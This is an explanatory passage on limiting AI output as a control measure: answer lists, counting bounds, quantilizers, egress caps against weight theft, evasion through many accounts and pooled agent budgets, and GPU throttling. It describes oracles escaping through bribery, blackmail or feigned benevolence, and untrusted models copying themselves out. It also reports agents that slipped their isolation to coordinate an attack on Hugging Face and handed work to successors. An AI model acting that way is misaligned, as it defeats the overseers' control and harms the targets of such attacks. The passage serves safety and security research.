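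A limit of one bit per second still lets out 86,400 bits a day, which is 10,800 characters at eight bits each, or roughly 1,800 words. A 256-bit encryption key would get out in just over four minutes. Limiting the rate of output therefore protects large files, such as model weights, much better than short secrets, such as passwords. Later proposals for AI restrict the number of possible answers instead of the rate.

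### The low-bandwidth oracle

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined such systems in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Even an oracle in a perfectly sealed computer affects the world through the people who read its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) draws on the earlier paper for ways an oracle might get itself released, including bribery, blackmail and feigned benevolence. It also mentions informal role-playing exercises in which the person playing the oracle surprisingly often persuaded the supervisor to release it.

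Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst-case oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward for escaping, and has at least one possible message that would lead to its escape. The low-bandwidth oracle removes that message by limiting the system to a list of allowed answers, which in the strictest version contains only "yes" and "no". An oracle limited to those two answers has no room to argue, whereas the slowed-down AI in the persuasion experiment still had about 55 words per message.

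For questions that need more varied answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter ones. If the shortest harmful message had six bits, every five-bit message would be safe, and five bits are enough to pick one of 32 options.

The proposal's weakness is that a message's length is a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows the question. A one-bit answer of "yes" to "Can we switch off the alarm?" could be disastrous. One therefore has to estimate the shortest harmful message separately for each question, and for some questions it may be a single bit, so no answer could be allowed. A list of answers that people have read and checked against the question seems a sounder basis for a limit than message length.

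The design also requires the oracle to care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that are individually safe but dangerous in combination. This is a strong assumption to make about an untrusted model. A simpler argument, based only on the number of possible answers, requires no assumption about the model's motives.

### The counting bound

Suppose a trusted source, such as a team of engineers or an older model that the developer understands well, produces *K* options. Each has a probability *p* of being harmful. The untrusted system then picks one, and in the worst case it picks a harmful option whenever there is one. Harm is then possible only if at least one of the *K* options is harmful. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

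probability of harm ≤ *p* + *p* + … + *p* = *Kp*.

Choosing among *K* options takes *b* = log₂ *K* bits, so the bound can also be written as 2ᵇ × *p*. If *p*, the risk of harm from picking an option at random, is one in a million, then letting the untrusted system choose among 16 options (four bits) raises the risk to at most 16 in a million.

| Bits of choice | Options | Probability of harm, if *p* is one in a million |
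|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At most 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | At most 1 in 500,000 |
| 4 | 16 | At most 1 in 62,500 |
| 10 | 1,024 | At most about 1 in 977 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | No guarantee |

The bound holds even if the options are not independent. If they are nearly identical, so that either all are harmful or none is, the true risk stays close to *p* and the bound overstates it.

Each extra bit doubles the bound, and at 20 bits it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Five freely chosen letters allow 26⁵, or about 11.9 million, combinations, so the bound gives no guarantee for a system that may write even one short word of its own choosing, let alone a 55-word message. The word may still be harmless, but showing that takes more than counting the possible outputs.

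Statisticians also use this inequality to limit how far analysts can mislead themselves by choosing a method after looking at the data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves it for that purpose. In that setting, the possible answers are fixed and the data are random. If each answer is bad for at most a fraction β of datasets, an analyst who chooses among *K* answers after seeing the data picks a bad one with probability at most *K*β.

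This version suits an oracle with a fixed list of answers, such as "yes" and "no", because the answers never change while the state of the world does. The relevant *p* is then the chance that an answer given with no knowledge of the situation would be harmful.

### Quantilizers and consensus sampling

Jessica Taylor arrived at a very similar limit by asking how to stop an AI from pursuing its goal too hard. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, presented in 2016, is the quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people have taken before, and ranks them by how well they would serve the goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 1/16, it picks from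 the best 6.25%.

Each action in that top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and all others become impossible. So if an ordinary action is harmful with probability *p*, the quantilizer's action is harmful with probability at most *p*/*q*. When *q* is 1/*K*, this limit is *Kp*, the same as the counting bound.

A quantilizer has to limit itself, so its designers must build it correctly, while a list constrains a system from outside whatever its goals are. For the same worst case, the quantilizer gets slightly better results. With *q* = 1/16, it picks at random from the top 6.25% of ordinary actions, so its average action is at about the 97th percentile. The best of 16 randomly drawn options averages about the 94th percentile (16/17). No rule that keeps every action within 16 times its ordinary frequency does better than the quantilizer.

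Both methods need a source that people already trust. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) covers the case where a developer has several models and believes that some are safe, but doesn't know which. The algorithm draws an answer from one of the models at random and calculates how likely each of the others was to give it. It tends to accept answers that several models were likely to give and to reject those that only one was likely to give. After *R* rejections, it gives no answer.

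If the developer assumes that *s* of the models are safe, the probability of a harmful answer is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the unsafe models have no more influence than someone choosing among *R* + 1 options, namely *R* answers from the safe models and no answer. With *R* = 15, that is 16 options, or four bits.

The system sometimes returns no answer. If two of three models are safe, and the probabilities those two assign to possible answers overlap by 20%, the chance of getting no answer is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 21% for *R* = 15. Bringing it below 1% takes *R* = 44, which raises the harm bound to 44 times the safe models' average. The overlap is usually far below 20% for long pieces of free text, so the method works best for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as a chemical formula.

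Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, using three sources, one of which hid an invented credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did, and the share of prompts without an answer fell from 37% at *R* = 1 to zero at *R* = 4. With so few prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%, and the researchers deliberately made the source that hid the number easy to catch.

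### Asking more than one question

Few people would build such a system to ask it a single question. Suppose it answers *n* questions, each with *K* options. The risks simply add up to

*n* × *K* × *p*

under two conditions. Any harm must come from a single option and not from several in combination, and each new option must have a probability of at most *p* of being harmful, whatever the system chose before. A hundred questions with 16 options each, at one in a million per option, then carry a total risk of at most 1 in 625.

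The first condition fails when answers combine. A thief can't use one digit of a credit card number, but can use all sixteen in the right order. Since *n* answers can form *K*ⁿ different sequences, the bound has to count sequences instead of options. If each sequence has a probability *c* of being harmful, the total risk is at most *K*ⁿ × *c*. With 16 options and *c* equal to one in a million, five questions allow 1,048,576 sequences, so the bound exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything. Adding up the options for each question would have put the risk at 1 in 12,500. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* multiplies the numbers of possible answers in the same way when analysts base each step on the results of earlier ones.

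Quantilizers have the same problem. A quantilizer that makes two decisions separately, each from the top eighth of ordinary actions, can make some pairs of actions 64 times as likely as usual. If it treated the pair as one decision, the factor would be only eight.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a tempting mistake. In their example, people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they need ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would come from a safe list of 32 messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and some of those might be dangerous. The procedure is acceptable only if people can verify the first half and finish with the first oracle before they consult the second.

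The second condition fails when earlier answers shape later lists. If the system chooses a plan and then chooses among steps for carrying it out, a bad choice of plan could make every later step riskier, even though the trusted source wrote all of them.

Where answers can combine, the developer therefore has to limit the total output as well as each answer. If each possible sequence of answers has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful and the developer accepts a total risk of 1 in 1,000, the system may answer nine yes-or-no questions, which have 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of answers. A tenth question would raise the upper bound on the risk to 1,024 in a million, slightly over the limit. This limit is far tighter than a token budget, and it doesn't reset the next day.

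### What the bound takes for granted

The chance that a list contains a harmful option is at most the number of options times *p*, the chance that any one option is harmful, and it is hard to prove that *p* is small. To show by testing that *p* is below one in a million, with 95% confidence, testers would have to examine about three million options and find no harmful ones. If they examine only 3,000 and find none, they can conclude only that *p* is below one in a thousand, so a list of 16 could contain a harmful option up to 1.6% of the time. Testers can also count only the harms they recognise. If the untrusted system helps to write the options, there is no reason to expect *p* to be small.

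*K* is easy to underestimate too, because it has to include everything a reader could notice. The result from Kalai and colleagues has *R* + 1 options rather than *R* because silence is also a possible answer. The Department of Defense's concern with response times also applies here. A system that can answer yes or no in any of 60 distinguishable seconds has 120 possible outputs, or almost seven bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time reduces this to one bit.

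A very short answer can also matter a great deal, since a limit on bits restricts how many outcomes the system can choose between, not how much depends on the choice. Suppose a regulator asks an oracle whether to approve a drug and will do whatever it recommends. If approval has a 30% probability of being harmful and rejection has a 5% probability, the bound on harm is 35%. The oracle has only one bit of choice, but the limit gives almost no protection because *p* was large to begin with.

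*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to show how much one bit of advice can help. Two players each choose one of two places to look for treasure. If only one chooses correctly, that player takes it all, and otherwise they split it. Without advice, each expects to get half. If an AI tells only one player where the treasure is, that player expects three quarters. If it tells both, each still gets half. The answer is the same length in both cases, so limiting its length does not control who benefits.

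Some answers help bring about the outcome they predict. If an oracle picks the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke built a toy model in which a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been anyway plus 60% of what the oracle predicts. A company that would otherwise have made 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6 and 16.2 if it predicts 20. When a one-word answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, the oracle is in effect choosing the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose right answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it.

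The bound doesn't weaken as systems become more capable, but its inputs then deserve less confidence, because a more capable system may recognise a harmful option that every human checker missed. Researchers in AI control, which aims to constrain untrusted models, combine several kinds of measure, so a short list of answers would be one of them. UK AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* says existing approaches are insufficient for systems vastly better than humans at scheming.

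### Which tasks survive

The limit applies only to the untrusted system's choice, so the chosen item can be any length. If a trusted model writes 16 versions of a fifty-page report and an untrusted model picks the best, the untrusted model contributes only four bits. The same is true if it selects one of 16 bridge designs that engineers have already checked, or one of 16 software fixes that have passed their tests. It's important to ask only for the top choice, because 16 candidates can be ranked in about 21 trillion ways, so a full ranking would carry about 44 bits.

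Choosing among *K* options makes any kind of answer at most *K* times as likely, which limits the system's benefit as well as its harm. If the trusted source produces a good answer 5% of the time, 16 independent attempts contain at least one good answer 56% of the time. If it does so once in a thousand attempts, the figure is only 1.6%. The method is therefore most useful where good answers are uncommon but not rare, and harmful ones are far rarer. It would not let people benefit from a discovery that only the untrusted system can make.

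Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest using an oracle to choose which of several research projects to fund. Nobody can observe how the rejected projects would have turned out, so they would fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does than the random one. That judgement can be entirely subjective. This would cost one extra grant per question, which a large funder could afford, but whoever lists the projects would still have to make sure that none of them is dangerous.

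Writing new software, tutoring a student and running an agent all require far more than a few bits of output, so a system restricted this way can't do them in their usual form. It can still help with longer problems if people can split them into parts and check each part as they go. In a machine with 1,024 components, for example, a repair crew could ask which of 32 sections contains a fault, test that section, and then ask which of its 32 components to replace. If the first answer is wrong, the crew learns this from the test before asking the second question.

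## Limiting outgoing traffic to prevent theft of model weights

An AI that can only pick from a short list of answers can't do most useful work. A much looser limit can still protect the model's weights, because they are so large that a cap on outgoing data can leave room for ordinary answers and still make copying them very slow. The cap works best for a model with few users, and for a popular one it mainly gives someone more time to notice the theft.

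### What a thief gains

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

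The word limits, token budgets and lists of allowed answers described so far run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights. As Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, a thief could run the model on other machines without the company's monitoring and safeguards. The developer can't undo the theft, because anyone with a copy can make more. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had permanently leaked by 2024.

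### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic announced its egress controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. It designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was such a model, though it had not established that it was.

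The egress controls limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that copying them out would require an unusual amount of traffic, which security systems could detect and block. Most of the more than 100 other security measures followed established practice, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, but Anthropic considered the egress controls more unusual.

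Anthropic called its 2025 bandwidth caps "preliminary" in the announcement and "experimental" in the full report, and did not disclose the permitted rate. It expected to eventually make the rate low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its network.

Introducing the caps has already helped Anthropic detect and respond to attacks, because it forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems. Anthropic also sees the caps as preparation for air-gapping (keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection), in case that becomes necessary. The Level 3 protections as a whole are designed to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not employees with direct access to the weights or the most capable state hackers.

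### Size divided by rate

The shortest time in which a file of size *S* can leave through a connection capped at rate *r* is

time = *S* / *r*.

Transferring one terabyte takes just under 3 hours at 100 megabytes a second, 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second, and more than three years at 10 kilobytes a second.

A careful defender should use a smaller *S* than the size of the file. RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file's size, since an incomplete or less precise copy might still be dangerous. A tenfold reduction shortens the 11.6 days to 28 hours.

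### Customers need bandwidth too

The cap can't be lower than the traffic that customers need. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, made a rough estimate of this traffic while studying a different limit, on data passing between chips. They considered 72 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, serving the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. At about 10,000 tokens a second per GPU and two bytes per token, the answers come to

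72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 million bytes a second,

or 1.44 megabytes. They describe 10,000 tokens as the upper end of the range, so many real systems would send less.

If a developer set the cap exactly at this level, the minimum copying times would be:

| Model size | One group of 72 GPUs | Ten groups | A hundred groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 16 days | 39 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 1 terabyte | 8 days | 19 hours | 1.9 hours |
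| 250 gigabytes | 2 days | 4.8 hours | 29 minutes |

The copying time falls to a tenth if usage is ten times higher, and to a quarter if the model is a quarter of the size. Smaller models also tend to produce more tokens per GPU, which shortens the time further. Images need more bandwidth than text. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had a small cluster generate one image every two seconds, traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, roughly half of what their estimate allows for all 72 GPUs generating text.

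A real cap would need headroom for busy hours, which would shorten the times in the table. But a thief who used the whole connection would leave no room for customers' answers, and customers would notice immediately.

A cap on total output would be stronger than a cap on speed. If a model's lifetime output were smaller than its weights, the developer could cap the total below the size of the weights, and the full weights could never leave over the network. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, thought this might be possible for a company's best model. Developers often trained on about 20 tokens per weight, and a company that expected customers to generate vastly more tokens than it used in training would probably do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore predicted that total output would be at most a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten)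 larger than the model, and possibly smaller.

For a popular model, the high end of that range looks more realistic. At two bytes per token, the text output of a one-terabyte model equals the size of its weights after 500 billion tokens, which a single group of 72 GPUs could produce in eight days. A hundred groups running at full speed for six months would send out about 2,300 times the model's size. Any cap on total output that allowed this much text would also be large enough to let the weights out. The developer of such a model therefore has to limit the rate of outgoing traffic and rely on detecting a theft before it is complete.

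### Time to notice

Suppose the security team needs a time *D* to detect a theft and cut the connection. The cap then has to satisfy

*r* < *S* / *D*.

For a one-terabyte model and a team that needs three days to detect a theft, the cap must be below 3.9 megabytes a second. With RAND's tenfold allowance, it must be below 0.39 megabytes a second, about a quarter of what one group of 72 GPUs sends to customers. With the same allowance, a team that needs an hour could set the cap at almost 28 megabytes a second, enough for 19 groups. Faster detection therefore lets a developer serve many more customers at the same level of protection.

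Without detection, a speed limit only delays the theft. If monitoring has a 5% chance of catching a theft each day, as in the earlier cyberattack example, it catches one that takes 11.6 days about 45% of the time and one that takes under 3 hours less than 1% of the time. Both rates are too low for a file this valuable. But bytes are as easy to count as tokens, so a good system should do much better than 5% a day.

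### What the security guidance recommends

RAND describes five security levels, each meant to withstand stronger attackers than the last. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. At that level, researchers who need to run their own code on the weights could do so in a secure environment whose total output stays below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. One of RAND's examples is a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about nine times as fast as RAND thinks a person can read, but sending a terabyte at that rate would take 285 years.

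Level 4 should stop most operations by leading state hacking groups. At this level, RAND wants hardware, such as cables with limited capacity, to enforce the cap on the combined traffic of all network connections. It suggests a total of perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year, but says more research is needed to set the figure accurately. At that rate, copying all the weights would take 20 years, or two years with the tenfold allowance.

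That limit would protect the weights very well, but it leaves very little output for customers. For a one-terabyte model, 5% a year is 1.6 kilobytes a second, or about 800 tokens a second. A single group of 72 GPUs could produce 900 times as much. RAND assumes that developers will want to offer their models online, but the limit in this example seems hard to reconcile with doing that on a large scale.

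Level 5, or SL5, is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for it, written on behalf of the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though they don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

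The draft would keep weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want this cap to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt, so copying the weights at the capped rate must take longer than any period that matters. They leave the rate to each organisation, which should base it on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave, and require other controls where it isn't.

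They mainly have in mind a laboratory that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, and this assumption is more plausible there than for a company with millions of customers. Such a laboratory can also reduce what leaves the enclave by putting systems that use a lot of data inside it, sending out summaries instead of full results, and removing hidden reasoning from answers. In the OpenAI sample response described earlier, removing the reasoning would cut the outgoing text by 86%.

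The main drawback of the bandwidth limit is that it makes training harder. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and anything too large for the capped connection has to travel between facilities on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, and list this as an open question.

They also recognise that an untrusted model might try to copy itself out, and treat this as a form of insider threat. The draft has no measures designed specifically for that case, but a hardware cap would still apply because it limits outgoing data whether a person or a model sends it.

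*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names model theft as a major threat and notes that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of traffic at their gateways. It presents this as an option and does not suggest a specific limit.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a stricter design for running finished models, with separate compartments and physically one-way data links. RAND thinks developers could build such centres with existing technology, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their fixed software and limited connections make them unsuitable for most other work.

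### Why this threshold is easier to calculate

A developer can look up the size of a weights file, and a more skilful attacker can't send the file through a capped cable any faster. Output limits meant to prevent persuasion or hacking are harder to set, because the developer doesn't know how much output is too much. A false personal story can persuade in a few dozen words, and the number of tokens needed for a cyberattack falls as models improve. The counting bound on a short list of answers also holds however capable the system is, but it depends on a probability of harm that is very hard to measure.

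The developer can't look up how small a dangerous model could be. RAND warns that rate limits may stop being workable if much smaller models acquire capabilities that nobody should spread. A cap of 50 gigabytes a year protects a one-terabyte model well, but a thief could extract a 50-gigabyte model within a year. An egress limit also doesn't prevent harm that users cause through ordinary access, since it has to let their conversations through.

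Limiting outgoing traffic also does not protect the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal a valuable training method. Any cap low enough to block a few lines of code would also block nearly all useful work. The paper instead recommends compartmentalisation, so that few people or systems hold the complete idea. A rival who learned the method would still need the data and computing power to train a model with it, whereas someone who stole the weights could start using the model almost at once.

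## How limits are evaded, add up and lose force

A cap on a data centre's outgoing traffic applies to every byte, regardless of who requested it. Most other output limits apply per message, conversation or account, so they restrict a person with one account far more than an organisation with thousands. They also become less effective when users switch to an uncapped model. The remedies mostly depend on identifying which accounts, agents or organisations are linked.

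### A thousand accounts under one cap

If a company allows each account 100,000 tokens a day, counting both input and output, one account would need two years to use the 73.1 million tokens that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took to solve AISI's hardest simulated network. A thousand accounts would have 100 million tokens a day, enough to finish in less than a day if they could continue one another's work. To limit those thousand accounts to a combined 100,000 tokens a day, the company would have to cut every account's allowance to 100 tokens, or about 75 words, a day, making the service unusable for everyone else.

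Some operators control thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes large-scale distillation of its models, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The company attributed over 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI developers, which it said used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 670 exchanges per account.

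Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports bigger campaigns later in the year. The largest, which the company attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, made over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Dividing exchanges by accounts gives very different daily averages:

| Campaign, as Anthropic attributed it | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
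|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, in one episode | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have been a real obstacle to the Alibaba campaign, which would have needed 30,000 accounts to keep up its peak pace. It would probably have made little difference to the other two, whose accounts averaged no more than an ordinary customer might use. (The averages could hide a few very busy accounts, which a cap would catch.)

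### A weaker persuader with a larger audience

Persuasion adds up in the same way. As a rough measure,

total influence = effect per conversation × people reached.

An unconstrained AI that shifts the attitudes of 10,000 people by 13.9 percentage points (pp) produces a total of 139,000 points of attitude change. If a cap slows it to a debater's pace and its effect falls to 9.7 pp, the total falls to 97,000. But if the capped AI reaches 20,000 people, the total is 194,000, which is 40% more than before the cap. An audience 43% larger is enough to restore the original total (1/0.7 = 1.43).

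The delay does little to limit the audience, since a model can answer other people while it waits.

Audience size also varies far more than persuasiveness does. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but is rarely that much more persuasive. The experiments on slowed AI fit this, since persuasiveness differed by only about a factor of three even between random laypeople and the unconstrained AI.

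Tappin's essay covers digital content in general, but a 15-minute conversation is much harder to spread than a post. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a persuasive AI may never reach its targets, because messaging and social media platforms check who is using them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) concluded that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracies, because campaigns had trouble getting enough people to talk to them.

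That paper's cost estimates are one reason not to dismiss caps on persuasiveness. Using simulations, it estimated that persuading one voter costs $48–$74 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. If a cap made each conversation 30% less effective and nothing else changed, the AI figure would rise to about $69–$106. The cap would remove much of the financial reason to use AI, but it wouldn't stop a campaign that was willing to pay.

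Limiting how many people one operator can contact would be better, since reach varies most. A developer can't easily do this, because it sees accounts and requests but often can't tell who will read the text. The platform that delivers the messages can count recipients directly.

### Agents that pool their budgets

A token budget for each agent may not restrict a group of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI meant to isolate had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources as its own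 computing budget ran down.

Handing over work uses tokens too, because the next agent has to read what the last one learned. If each of *k* agents has a budget *B* and spends *H* of it on catching up, the group has

*k* × (*B* − *H*)

tokens left for new work. With 20 agents, budgets of 2.5 million and 100,000 tokens of catching up, that comes to 48 million, nearly as good as a single agent with 50 million. If catching up takes 2 million tokens, only 10 million remain. A small budget per agent therefore still has some effect on work that is hard to summarise, but it would be unwise to rely on this when the agents can share files.

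It is safer to give the whole task one budget shared by all agents. The same applies to an untrusted model that may only choose from a short list. If a hundred copies each choose among 16 options, each copy can send at most four bits, but copies that can coordinate can send 400 bits in total, and the counting bound then guarantees nothing.

### Switching to another model

Users who reach a limit can take their work elsewhere. The best open-weight models, which run without their developers' limits, are some months behind the best commercial ones. A determined user will choose whichever is more useful, the capped stronger model or the uncapped weaker one. One company's limit therefore can't reduce harm below what the best uncapped alternative makes possible.

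Suppose a cap lowers a model's persuasive effect from 13.9 percentage points to 9.7, but an uncapped rival model achieves 12. A propagandist who switches to the rival loses 1.9 points instead of 4.2. Tightening the cap further would not reduce that propagandist's effect, though it would still inconvenience everyone who stayed with the capped model.

Distillation can narrow the gap between capped and uncapped models. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that the danger multiplies if their developers release them openly. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. A filter that looks for dangerous subjects would let such exchanges through, which is a reason to limit the quantity of output.

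Resold access is a different problem, because the buyer gets the strong model itself. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. Some resellers also save their customers' exchanges and sell them to AI developers, who can read the answers without using any of their own allowance. In one of Anthropic's criminal cases, an attacker used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks. A usage limit would have counted that work against the victim's allowance, although a sudden jump in usage might have alerted the victim.

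Limits lose force over time even if nobody switches, because newer models do more with each token.

### When one company's limit still helps

According to Anthropic, Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but eventually gave up because the safeguards were spoiling its results. Its employees moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards weaker. The safeguards on Fable restricted cyber content, not the amount of output, but an output cap could similarly protect one model's skills while sending copiers to other models.

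Output limits help most when the restricted model is well ahead of others, because defenders can use the months before other models catch up to fix weaknesses. This may be the case for attacks on well-defended networks.

A company's limit also matters where the company supplies the audience. Anyone can download a persuasive model, but that doesn't give them the millions of people who already use a popular chatbot. A limit on how often the chatbot may argue for a political position would therefore be hard to evade by switching to a downloaded model.

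Substitution is also much less of a problem when the developer distrusts the model itself. Unlike a customer, the model can't simply switch to a competitor. It would have to escape, recruit other systems or persuade a person to help, and other controls can target each of those routes.

### Counting people and organisations

Providers can counter the use of multiple accounts by checking who is behind them. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from countries it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. If such checks stopped nine in ten fake accounts, an operator who wanted 1,000 would have to create 10,000. That would multiply the cost by ten, which could bankrupt a spammer but might not deter a large company. The checks are also less useful against stolen accounts, whose registered owners are real.

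Banned accounts are easy to replace. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the Alibaba campaign quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together. A limit could also apply to a whole organisation. A limit of 100,000 exchanges a day would have cut the campaign's peak daily volume by 97%, however many accounts it used.

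Organisations can be fake too. Anthropic found that a network of fraudulent dating apps had used a "fleet of throwaway organizations". A limit per organisation needs some proof that each organisation exists and is separate from the others.

No company can count a user's requests to its competitors, so Anthropic also shares technical signs of copying with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms helped it identify some of the February campaigns. Copying may be unusually easy to trace because it produces huge numbers of similar requests aimed at a few skills. A scam or political campaign whose conversations all differ would probably be harder to trace.

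The largest measured improvement came from restricting what each exchange reveals. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that copiers obtained about 90–99% less data after new methods were introduced. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. This still works when the copier has thousands of accounts, because every exchange becomes less useful.

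A 90% cut applied to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would still leave the equivalent of 15 million, almost as many as all three February campaigns together. Anthropic also can't measure copying that it hasn't detected.

### Slowing the chips themselves

Hardware could limit a model without anyone counting accounts. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) designed four controls that could slow AI work on a GPU while it is running. They chose hardware because a capable model with broad access to a computer might alter software-only limits.

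A GPU's cores constantly fetch numbers from memory. Each core has its own small memory, and all the cores share a larger one, the L2 cache. The controls restrict these two memories, and their effects depend on what the model is doing. It processes many tokens of a prompt at once, but generates an answer one token at a time and spends much of that time waiting for memory.

| Control | Speed lost while reading | Speed lost while writing |
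|---|---|---|
| Use an eighth of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Make the L2 cache respond eight times as slowly to each request | 3% | 80% |
| Let the L2 cache send an eighth as many responses | 66% | 19% |
| Let cores use an eighth of their own memory's ports at once | 63% | 17% |

These figures come from simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, and nobody has built a chip with the controls. Estimates for three complete open-weight models followed the same pattern. Of the four controls, only the longer L2 delay greatly slows writing, so it is the important one for an output limit.

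The controls would be cheap to add. Three of them need between about 5,000 and 11,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), and the fourth needs none. When Ma and colleagues switched on the three that slow reading in the middle of a simulated task, speed settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. Even 80,000 cycles take only about 57 millionths of a second on an A100. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip in the units.)

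Ma and colleagues ran six ordinary GPU programs, from scientific computing to graphics. The controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language model, except for one physics simulation that relies heavily on the cores' own memory. Switching off cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

Software would be unable to reach the controls. A model could try to rewrite its own code to suit the reduced memory, but Ma and colleagues argue that it would gain little, because the standard code they tested already adapts. It could also switch to a smaller model, which they count as a success for the controls. All this assumes that nobody can alter the chip or forge the signal that activates the controls.

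An 80% loss leaves a fifth of the original speed, which is still very fast. The AI in the persuasion experiments wrote more than 17,000 words a minute, and a fifth of that is 3,400, about 100 times a debater's pace. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical 15.4-hour attack would take at most 77 hours, giving defenders about two and a half extra days, but it could still succeed. An operator with five times as many chips could restore the total output, though each copy of the model would still be slow.

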